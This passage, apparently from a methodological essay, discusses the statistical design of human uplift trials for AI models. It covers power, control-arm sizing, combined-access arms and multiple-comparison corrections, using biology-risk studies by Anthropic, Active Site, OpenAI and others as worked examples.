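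| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value | Can pass at 5%? | Can pass at 2.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 matched pairs of teams | 16 | 12.5% | No | No |
| 6 matched pairs | 64 | 3.1% | Yes | No |
| 7 matched pairs | 128 | 1.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 teams against 4, unmatched | 70 | 2.9% | Yes | No |
| 5 teams against 5, unmatched | 252 | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |

A design that passes these limits can produce a significant result, but with five teams per arm it would still have very little power to detect a medium effect. But the calculation takes a minute and doesn't require guessing the effect size, so testers can use it to rule out a design before they recruit anyone.

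### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has compared individuals, rather than teams, who had access to its models with individuals who had only the internet. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers a trial with three arms: internet only, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for part of a biological attack. Average scores were 25% with the internet only, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic reports this as uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

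Both ratios divide by the same control average, so they depend on who happened to be in the control arm. The ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 3.2 if that arm had averaged 20%, and 2.1 if it had averaged 30%.

Suppose each arm has ten people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each arm's average then has a standard error of 4.7 points, which is 19% of the control arm's average but only 8% of the Opus 4 arm's. The uncertainty in the ratio of the two averages depends on these relative errors, and combining them gives a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 3.8. The control arm contributes 86% of the variance.

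Testers who want a precise ratio should therefore put more people in the control arm than the square-root rule suggests. With these averages and a single AI arm, the control arm should be about two and a half times as large as the AI arm. The effect is even stronger for rare successes. In the earlier example, where four models each raise success from 5% to 25%, the control arm's best share was 20% for measuring the difference in success rates. For measuring the ratio, it is about 56%. (The formula is rough here, since 56% of 150 people would produce only about four successes.)

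Ratios also have a ceiling. If the control arm averages 25%, perfect plans in the other arm would give only a fourfold uplift, so the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example could not be observed on that scale.

The separate arms allow a comparison of the two models. The 21-point difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 does not depend on the control arm. With ten people per arm and the same assumed spread, it would be about 3.1 standard errors, which is significant even after correcting for three comparisons. Sonnet 4's 17-point advantage over the internet would be significant on its own but would just miss the corrected threshold.

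Later trials used participants with more expertise. In a 2025 trial, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic tested 33 PhD-level biologists on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Scores averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, although even the best plans were not fully workable.

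The Mythos Preview scores give a ratio of 1.73, which is lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4 a year earlier. This does not mean that the newer model helps less, because the tasks and participants were different and a control average of 0.37 caps the ratio at 2.7. To compare models from different years, testers would have to put both in the same trial.

A sample of 33 split into two equal arms can detect an effect of about 1.0 standard deviation with 80% power. With three arms of 11, the smallest detectable difference between two arms rises to about 1.3 standard deviations, before any correction for multiple comparisons. A trial of this size can show that a model gives very large uplift over internet access alone, but it can distinguish two successive models only if their effects differ enormously.

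### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's November 2026 pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human work to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model).

The fixed task stops participants from holding back tasks, as they did in METR's earlier developer study, and removes variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, add that time records in that study were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. They also suspect that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part. A fixed task does not affect who agrees to take part, and the result applies to one programming task.

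METR expresses the result, 4.4 hours against eight, as a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This measure depends on how quickly progress slows down. If both groups make most of their improvements in the first few hours and then gain very little, a small difference in the quality of the final program could correspond to several hours of work, and so to a large speed-up. If progress were steady, the same speed-up would mean a much bigger difference in quality. Also reporting the difference in the program's running time would show which had happened.

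METR published the work as a research note, a format that gets less review than its full reports, and describes it as a pilot of the method. Suppose a larger version recorded how long each person takes to reach a fixed goal. Times are usually skewed, so it is better to analyse their natural logarithms, which turns a 1.8-fold speed-up into a difference of 0.59. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning a typical slow participant takes about 1.6 times as long as an average one, the study would need roughly 12 people per arm for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it would need about 30.

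Those numbers are manageable, but they depend on a large difference between the two models. To detect a speed-up of 1.2 times, the study would need about 118 people per arm even with the smaller standard deviation. Comparing models directly therefore works best when one model is much more capable than the other.

### Agents and specialised tools

All the biology trials described here tested people working with general-purpose chatbots. None had a separate arm for AI agents or specialised biological software, so testers can't learn from these trials how much either would add to what a chatbot provides.

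In the closest comparison, a robotics study, Anthropic had two human teams attempt the same tasks, one with Claude and one without, and later gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both teams and the model completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and the model alone took less than ten.

The human comparison has one team per arm. There are only two ways to assign two teams to two arms, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 50%. The team with Claude was twice as fast, but it might have been twice as fast even without Claude. Timing both teams on four tasks doesn't help much, because the same people did all four.

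The result for the model alone is more convincing, because the choice of people is unlikely to explain an almost 19-fold gap between it and the faster team. But it measures something different from an arm in which people direct an agent. The two could give similar results if the agent does nearly all the work, but they could differ a lot if people have to handle equipment or decide what to attempt.

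### Large online trials

Some researchers have had the resources to run many arms. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control arm that could use any source they liked. Participants read short descriptions of medical problems, then tried to identify the condition and choose what kind of care to seek.

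People using chatbots identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control arm on either measure. The models alone identified conditions in 94.9% of cases.

Four equal arms of about 325 people each would give about 89% power to detect the modest effect of 0.25 standard deviations, or 79% after correcting for three comparisons. The four-arm version of the running example has 19% and 9% power, respectively. The confidence interval for the difference between two arms' success rates would extend about seven percentage points either side of the estimate, counting one answer per person. A failure to find uplift is therefore much more informative here than in RAND's study.

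Separate arms also help to explain why people did not benefit from a chatbot. In a single-model trial, the cause could be a fault in that one chatbot. When three models from different companies all do well alone and none of them helps people, the cause is more likely to be how people and chatbots exchange information.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a still larger study. Across three experiments, 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models, some specially trained to persuade. The study measured how far the models moved people's opinions, not uplift as defined here, but its design is relevant because it shows what a very large sample makes possible.

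If those participants were spread evenly over 19 model arms and a control arm, each arm would have about 3,850 people. The minimum detectable effect would be 0.06 standard deviations for a single comparison with the control arm and 0.09 after correcting for all 19 comparisons. Comparing every pair of models would require 171 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would raise the minimum detectable effect to about 0.1. The actual experiments divided people in more complicated ways because they also varied the instructions given to the models and whether the models personalised their arguments.

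Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that both were likely to matter more than using a larger model or personalising the arguments. If uplift works similarly, a study that uses all its arms to compare models could miss larger differences due to how people set up and use them. Persuasion is very different from laboratory work, though, so these results give a reason to test such variations but don't show how they would affect uplift.

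Three features make it easy to add arms to these online trials. The tasks are short, so each extra participant adds minutes, or perhaps half an hour, of work. At half an hour each, all 1,298 people in the medical trial would have worked for about 650 hours, less than the 720 hours available to three of RAND's teams. Researchers can quickly recruit participants from the general public through online panels. Scoring needs little or no expert time, because researchers can check medical answers against a prepared list, and people rate their own political opinions.

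In RAND's study, each team could use up to 240 hours, and members needed experience in biology, strategy or language models. Eight experts then met for two days to finalize the scores of 14 plans. Detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take about 400 teams, which at the same rates would require up to about 95,000 hours of work and about 450 expert-days of scoring.

Mouton and colleagues suggest that experts discuss only the plans with large disagreements, because the experts in their study mostly agreed before they met. They also suggest giving all teams the same background information and more specific instructions, which would save time and remove some of the variation between teams. If these changes reduced the standard deviation by 30%, the number of teams required would fall by about half. That would still leave about 200 teams, so a study of this kind would have to look for a larger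 effect, test fewer models or use shorter tasks.

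## Trials that put several models in one arm

With a combined-access arm, the running example would still have two groups, one of 75 people with only the internet and one of 75 with the internet and a choice of four models. With only one comparison, the study would keep the 86% power of a two-arm design for an effect of 0.5 and need no correction for multiple tests. Adding a fifth model would not make either group smaller.

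The effect may not be 0.5, however, because it depends on how people use the models. Suppose one of the four models gives uplift of 0.5 and the others give none. If participants quickly settle on the useful model, the effect for the whole arm is close to 0.5. If they divide their time evenly and benefit in proportion, it is only 0.125, and power falls to 12%. A design with separate arms of 30 has a 49% chance of detecting the useful model, or 29% with a Bonferroni correction. The combined-access arm has a better chance of detecting an effect only if uplift is at least 0.32, or 0.23 if the separate arms would need the correction, which is roughly half to two thirds of the best model's effect. The effect could also exceed 0.5 if the models have different strengths or if people use one model to check another.

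### The Active Site trial

The eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* put models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in one arm. Active Site, a research non-profit that studies what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus those models.

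People in the LLM arm could switch between models or use several at once. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the researchers assigned them to arms. Firewalls blocked AI tools in the control arm, but four of its 76 participants later admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change any conclusion.

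Participants attempted five tasks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production), which together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus, and assessors did not know which arm each sample came from.

Active Site based its sample size on pilot work, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete all three tasks. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the researchers needed about 75 people per arm. A one-sided test can detect only a benefit, so its threshold is 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The same plan with a two-sided test would have required 89 people per arm.

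The actual success rates were much lower. Five of the 76 people in the internet arm completed the core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the LLM arm (5.2%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.76). The table compares the pilot estimates with the results for each task:

| Task | Expected: internet | Expected: LLM | Actual: internet | Actual: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
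| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planning assumptions were almost exactly right for internet users' success at cell culture but much too high for success at the other two tasks. The researchers also expected AI to help most with molecular cloning, where the LLM arm did slightly worse, perhaps partly because of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the models' advice. Dropout does not explain the low rates, which rise only to 7.8% and 6.3% when the analysis is limited to the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

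### What the result rules out

The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with LLMs to 6.9 points better. The benefit assumed in the plan, 21.6 points, is far outside that interval, so the trial is good evidence against an effect that large.

The trial gives little information about the ratio of success rates. The LLM arm's success rate was 0.79 times the internet arm's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so mid-2025 models could have cut a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. Two more successes in the LLM arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

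The difference and the ratio give such different impressions because success was rare. That made the standard error of the difference about half what the plan implied. But the precision of the ratio depends on the number of successes, and the whole trial had only nine.

The researchers later recalculated the trial's power using the internet arm's actual success rate. They expressed the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the two arms' odds of success (the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail). The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to 17.4%. By the formula given earlier, the success rate would have had to triple, to about 20%, for the trial to have 80% power.

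### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a companion survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the LLM arm would complete the core tasks.

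Active Site contacted the institute only after the trial had started, so the forecasts could not have influenced the trial's size. The next table shows what the forecasts would have implied. Its last two columns use a one-sided 5% test, as the trial's plan did.

| Source | Internet | LLM | People per arm for 90% power | Power with the actual sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 73 | 91% |
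| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 116 | 77% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 279 | 46% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 386 | 37% |

(Each rate is a median, so the two rates in a row may not come from the same person.)

Every group of forecasters expected a smaller difference than Active Site had planned for. The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, but still expected LLMs to double the success rate. If Active Site had collected these forecasts before recruiting, it would have had good reason to choose an easier main outcome or a larger sample. Such a survey costs little compared with an eight-week trial, and disagreement between the groups shows how uncertain the planned success rates are.

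### What separate arms would have shown

If Active Site had instead given each company's models their own arm, the trial would have had four arms of about 38 people, including the internet arm. At the internet arm's actual success rate, an average of two or three people per arm would have completed the core tasks. Even if AI made no difference, there would have been a 27% chance that at least one arm had nobody complete them.

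If two of the 38 internet users had succeeded, a company's arm would have needed eight successes for a significant result on the trial's one-sided exact test. After a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, it would have needed ten, a success rate of 26%. Only 6% of participants in the trial succeeded. The trial would have had almost no chance of detecting a difference between the companies.

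Separate arms would have had the best chance of detecting an effect in cell culture, because more than half of participants succeeded at that task and the LLM arm did noticeably better. If the true success rates were the 55% and 69% that the trial found, its two arms had about 54% power to detect the difference, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). If each company had its own arm, with 38 people per arm, each company's comparison would have had 34% power, or 18% after correction for multiple comparisons.

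Separate arms would have been a poor choice even if the plan's success rates had been correct. Power for each company would have been 69%, or 50% after correction, compared with 91% for the design Active Site used.

Combining the models was therefore the right decision, but it could not make up for so few people succeeding. To detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% power, a two-arm trial would need about 250 people per arm. A four-arm trial would need about 1,000 people in total, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

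### A large effect found with few people

A second study also combined the models but found a large effect with far fewer people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Participants in the LLM condition could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, several Claude models and others, along with a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports.

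Ten people in the study, who had no science background, answered questions from six of the task sets over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, worked on the two sets of longer tasks. Each of them typically did one task in one randomly assigned condition.

Across all tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with LLMs (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe answers with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5.

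This study could detect an effect partly because it had many scored answers. Its six question sets contained 206 questions, and nearly every question was answered by two people, which gave about 390 answers from ten people. In the Active Site trial, each person contributed a single yes or no to the main outcome. A higher baseline success rate does not explain the result, because this study's 5% baseline is close to the 6.6% in the Active Site trial's internet arm.

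If all the answers were independent, detecting a rise from 5% to 17.5% with 80% power would take 97 answers in each condition. The study had about twice as many. Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at biology questions than others. But each of the ten people worked in both conditions, so differences in general ability mostly cancel out when the two averages are compared.

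Variation in how much people benefit from AI doesn't cancel. Suppose each person's benefit differs from the average by about 10 percentage points. With ten people, this adds a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it. Variation in the answers contributes 3.1 points, and the two combine to give a standard error of 4.4 points. An improvement of 12.5 points is still 2.8 standard errors, which is large enough to detect with ten people. The study would almost certainly have missed an improvement of three points, which is less than one standard error.

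The longer tasks had about 15 people each, enough to detect only very large differences. On one programming task, average scores were 0.78 with LLMs and 0.17 without. On a long virology task, people with LLMs scored slightly lower (0.53 compared with 0.58). That result is weak evidence about whether LLMs help with such work, because a comparison of seven people with eight has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.45 standard deviations. The researchers had also given everyone the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching an LLM could have helped with.

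The two studies can be compared on the same scale. If LLMs had multiplied the odds of success in Active Site's laboratory by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, which the trial had roughly 90% power to detect. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, but it gives fairly strong evidence that the uplift on computer-based questions did not carry over to the full sequence of laboratory tasks.

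### What a combined-access arm cannot show

Usage logs measure how popular each model in a combined-access arm was, but they can't identify which one made the difference, because the trials randomly assigned only access to AI and participants chose which models to use. In the Active Site trial, OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the tokens (the pieces of words that models generate), Google's produced 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages.

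Suppose 80 people can choose between two equally helpful models, A and B. Half of the people are skilled and succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 20% of the time. If 30 of the 40 skilled people choose A and 30 of the 40 others choose B, then 50% of A's users succeed, compared with 30% of B's. The logs would show this gap of 20 percentage points even though the models are equally helpful.

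The bias can also go the other way, because people who are stuck may send more messages or try a second model, which makes heavy use look harmful. In the Active Site trial, people who used LLMs more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation of extra use, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to better results. The evidence is weak because the interval includes a near-tripling of the odds and struggling participants may have asked for more help.

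Logs also can't show what would happen if one model were unavailable. If a third of messages go to Gemini, its users might switch to ChatGPT and do equally well without it. Or Gemini might be the only model that can handle an essential step, and losing it would then matter far more than its share of messages suggests. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models, and a combined-access arm does not measure this.

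Testers could measure one model's contribution by adding a third arm that has every model except that one. In the running example, that gives three arms of 50. Suppose full access gives uplift of 0.5 and removing one model lowers it to 0.4. The study would have about an 8% chance of detecting the difference, and it would need nearly 1,600 people in each of the two AI arms for 80% power. When several models can do the same job, each one contributes little on its own, so measuring its contribution takes a very large sample.

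A less demanding design keeps one AI arm but randomizes which model opens by default. Participants can still switch models, which keeps the arm realistic but means their final choice isn't random. Many people will ignore the default, however. If it changes the main model for 30% of participants, and one model gives 0.25 more uplift than the other, the expected difference between the two halves of the arm is only 0.075. The running example would have about 6% power to detect that, barely above the false positive rate.

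A disappointing result in a combined-access arm is also hard to interpret, because participants may have chosen badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about half of the people with LLMs expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. On most task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than people with access to several. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.49 and people with LLMs scored 0.25. A combined-access arm measures the benefit people get when they choose among models themselves, which can be much less than the best model could give them.

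### New models during the trial

Both studies added models after they had started. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection.

Adding new models partway through the Active Site trial does not bias the comparison between arms, since everyone in the LLM arm got them on the same day and the control arm continued as before. It does make the result harder to describe, because the trial tested a changing set of models and most of the work took place before GPT-5 was available. Comparing progress before and after day 28 would not isolate GPT-5's effect, because participants also had more than five weeks of practice by then.

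A new model can't affect the overall result much if few people use it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and the researchers found that it had no significant impact on the results. If a new model raises its users' scores by 0.5 and 11% of the arm uses it, the arm's average rises by 0.055. Even a separate study with the running example's 150 participants, comparing people who have the new model with people who don't, would have about 6% power to detect that increase. We would therefore expect to find no significant impact whether or not the model was useful.

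Models released during a trial are harder to handle when each model has its own arm. Testers have to leave the new model out, replace the model in an existing arm partway through, or open another arm whose participants have less time. In a combined-access arm, they can add the new model, which keeps the arm closer to what people outside the study are using.

### The cost of another model

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Luca Righetti writes in the essay for METR that adding a model is straightforward, which is true if the model goes into an existing arm. The researchers have to set up access and perhaps teach people how to use the new model, but they don't need more participants, laboratory space or assessments. The heaviest user in the LLM arm used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost about $105 even at $75 per million tokens.

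A separate estimate for the new model would require a new arm, which costs far more. To make that arm as large as the others, Active Site would have had to recruit about 76 more people for 156 hours each. At the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid participants without programming skills, wages alone would come to about $330,000. Active Site would also have needed more materials, more samples to assess and another equipped space, since participants in its two arms worked in separate rooms.

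Recruitment may have limited the trial more than money did. Active Site aimed for 160 participants and enrolled 153, and adding a third arm of the same size would have raised the total to about 230. Dividing the 153 among three arms would have left 51 in each. Even with the success rates in the original plan, power for each AI arm would then have fallen from 91% to 79%, or to 69% after correcting for two comparisons.

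## Which comparisons should come first

A study with 150 participants can't give precise answers about every model and tool, so testers have to decide in advance which question matters most. Their choice determines which arms the study needs and which test gets the full 5% error rate.

### Four comparisons and the decisions they inform

The broadest question is whether AI helps at all. To answer it, testers compare people who have only the internet with people in a combined-access arm, who can use every model and tool that a serious user could get. This comparison suits a government that wants to know whether there is a risk to manage.

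A developer about to release a model has a narrower question, which is how much the model would add to the tools people already have. Those tools include older models, some of which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them and nobody can withdraw them. The release comparison therefore tests the full toolkit, including the new model, against the existing tools. A component comparison removes one item from the toolkit, such as a specialised biology program, to see whether restricting it would make much difference. A model comparison puts two models in separate arms to help decide which needs stronger safeguards.

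| Comparison | Decision it informs | Assumed effect | Power with 50 people per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit against internet only | Whether there is a risk at all | 0.5 | 71% | 63 |
| Toolkit against existing tools | Whether to release the new model | 0.25 | 24% | 252 |
| One model against another | Which model needs stronger safeguards | 0.15 | 12% | 698 |
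| Toolkit with and without one component | What to restrict | 0.1 | 8% | 1,570 |

The effect sizes are assumptions, but the general pattern is likely to hold because two arms that share most of their tools will usually get similar results. Of the four comparisons, only the toolkit comparison is realistic with 150 people. It also makes sense to do it first, because if the toolkit doesn't help anyone, there is little reason to restrict one of its components.

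The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want each study's control condition to match the decision the study will inform. For a developer, that suggests the release comparison. But its reference point moves with every release, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive models each add 0.1, the total uplift is 0.5, but a study of any one release with 50 people per arm has only an 8% chance of detecting that release's contribution. Including an internet-only arm lets a study measure the total uplift.

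However, the control arm is getting harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic has described a control condition as "2023 level online resources", but search engines now have AI built in and websites increasingly carry AI-written text. If these changes raise the control arm's scores by 0.1, the toolkit's measured effect falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and power with 50 people per arm falls from 71% to 52%.

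### Testing in a preset order

In fixed-sequence testing, researchers write down the order of their comparisons before the study starts. They test each one in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first result that isn't significant.

This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% without correcting for multiple comparisons. A false positive can occur only in a comparison with no real effect. Researchers have at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the first such comparison in the order significant, and unless they do, they never reach the later ones.

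In the running example, the testers could have three arms of 50: internet only, existing tools and the full toolkit. The table gives power for the toolkit and release comparisons in two situations. In the first, the existing tools help, so the toolkit's advantage is 0.5 over the internet and 0.25 over the existing tools. In the second, the existing tools make people perform worse, as AI did in METR's early-2025 study of developers, so the toolkit's advantage is 0.25 over the internet and 0.5 over the existing tools.

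| Method | Older tools help: toolkit comparison | Older tools help: release comparison | Older tools hinder: toolkit comparison | Older tools hinder: release comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 2.5% each | 60% | 16% | 16% | 60% |
| Preset order, toolkit first | 71% | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| Preset order, release first | 22% | 24% | 22% | 71% |
| Graphical method, 4% and 1% | 67% | 22% | 23% | 50% |

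If the older tools help, testing the toolkit first gives both comparisons more power than Bonferroni would. Power for the release comparison is then 22%, close to the 24% it would have as the study's only test. Testing the release comparison first lowers power for the toolkit comparison from 71% to 22%, because testing usually stops before reaching it.

Even with the toolkit comparison first, there is a 29% chance that it fails and formal testing stops there. Suppose the toolkit arm scores 0.38 higher than the internet arm (p = 0.057) and 0.50 higher than the arm with existing tools (p = 0.012). The testers could report that the new model adds something if they had used Bonferroni, since 0.012 is below 0.025, but not if they had used a preset order, because the first comparison wasn't significant. They could still publish the second estimate and its confidence interval, but only as an exploratory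 finding.

Graphical methods reduce this risk. Testers divide the 5% among the comparisons and draw arrows to show where each share goes if its comparison is significant. In the table's last row, the toolkit comparison starts with 4% and the release comparison with 1%. If either is significant, its share passes to the other, which the testers can then test at the full 5%. This lowers power for the toolkit comparison from 71% to 67% when the older tools help, but raises power for the release comparison from 22% to 50% when they hinder. That seems a good trade unless the testers are very sure of their ranking.

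Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of comparisons. The testers could use the toolkit comparison as the gate and test it at 5%. If it is significant, they test the next group, the release comparison and a component comparison, at 2.5% each. They test both even if one is not significant, whereas a single sequence would stop at the first non-significant result.

None of these methods increases the sample size. If earlier studies have already shown that toolkits like this one help, the toolkit comparison will probably be significant and leave the full error rate for later comparisons, but its internet-only arm still takes a third of the sample. Dropping that arm and putting 75 people in each of the other two would raise the power to detect an effect of 0.25 in the release comparison from 22% to 33%.

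### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows what can happen when a study has many outcomes and does not rank them. The trial recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, so each of the four cells contained 25 people. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

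Everyone did five tasks, and the researchers measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI ran a one-sided test for every measure, task and group, applied a Bonferroni correction and found nothing significant. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else.

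The trial's five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. If the correction for multiple comparisons covered all of them, each test had to be significant at the 0.1% level. With 25 people per arm, the power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would then be about 9%, compared with 55% for a single one-sided test at the 5% level. The smallest effect detectable with 80% power would be about 1.1 standard deviations instead of 0.7. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial could detect only very large effects.

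Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction had hidden a real effect. The correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many tests without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. In this study, the hypothesis that a language model makes people more accurate was obvious from the start. In his view, the researchers should have combined the accuracy scores and run one test. Walsh describes this argument as the core of the public criticism of the study.

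Marcus is right that total accuracy deserved a test of its own. In a preset order, it could have been tested first at the full 5% significance level, followed by the tests for each task. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had named that test before seeing the data, because completeness or the share of high scores could also have served as the main outcome. Choosing among them afterwards raises the chance of a false positive, which the correction is meant to limit.

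Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker than it looks. More experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and he compares this to five coin flips all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results aren't independent, because the same people did every task. If the GPT-4 arm happened to contain stronger experts, it would tend to lead on all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on any two tasks, the probability is about 1 in 6. He also cites one task at which four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would occur 17% of the time, according to an exact test.

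He proposes a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which the researchers commit to publicly in advance. For an effect of 0.5, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 100 experts, twice as many as OpenAI had.

### Whether separate models need a correction

OpenAI's tests covered several outcomes of one treatment. Medical statisticians disagree more about trials in which several treatments share a control arm. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that distinct treatments should not require a correction. Two drugs tested in separate trials would each be tested at the full 5% significance level, and combining the trials does not change what researchers claim about either drug. This reasoning does not extend to different doses of one drug, because success at any dose would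 support the claim that the drug works, and each extra dose adds another chance to make that claim wrongly.

Those who favour correction argue that a p-value just below 0.05 for one of many treatments in a trial deserves more scepticism than the same p-value in a two-arm trial. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, give this as the motivation for limiting the family-wise error rate, and add that regulators expect such control for confirmatory claims. According to Molloy and colleagues, guidance from the US and European drug regulators clearly supports correction for several doses or regimens of one treatment but is less clear on distinct treatments. The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires a correction for distinct treatments as well.

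Researchers differ in practice. Of the 90 British trials with results that Lee and colleagues examined, 33 corrected for multiple comparisons. Sixteen used Bonferroni, the most common method, and 11 tested the comparisons in a preset order. Three others named one comparison as primary and treated the rest as secondary. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* found adjustment in nine of 15 trials of related treatments but only two of eight trials of distinct ones. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern in their larger sample, and in 37 of 97 trials their reviewers disagreed or were unsure whether the treatments were related.

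AI models would be just as hard to classify. Two versions of the same chatbot resemble two doses of a drug, and a chatbot and a protein-design program are clearly distinct, but chatbots from rival companies fall in between. The claim the testers plan to make is a more useful guide to whether they should correct for multiple comparisons. If they will announce that "AI gives uplift" when any of four models succeeds, they have four chances to be wrong and should correct. If four developers will each decide about their own model, each can reasonably use an uncorrected result. A claim that all four models give uplift also needs no correction, because every test has to succeed.

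As a compromise, Wason and Robertson propose controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, testers order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own threshold. For four tests, the thresholds are multiples of 0.05/4, or 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. Testers find the largest p-value that meets its threshold and count it and all smaller ones as significant. With the p-values from the Holm example (0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200), three results are significant, because 0.030 is below 0.0375. Holm's method gave two and Bonferroni gave one.

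The method is most useful when testers expect several models to work and can tolerate an occasional mistake among them. In Wason and Robertson's simulations, it performed about as well as family-wise correction with three treatments and noticeably better with five or more. A 150-person uplift study should rarely have that many arms.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

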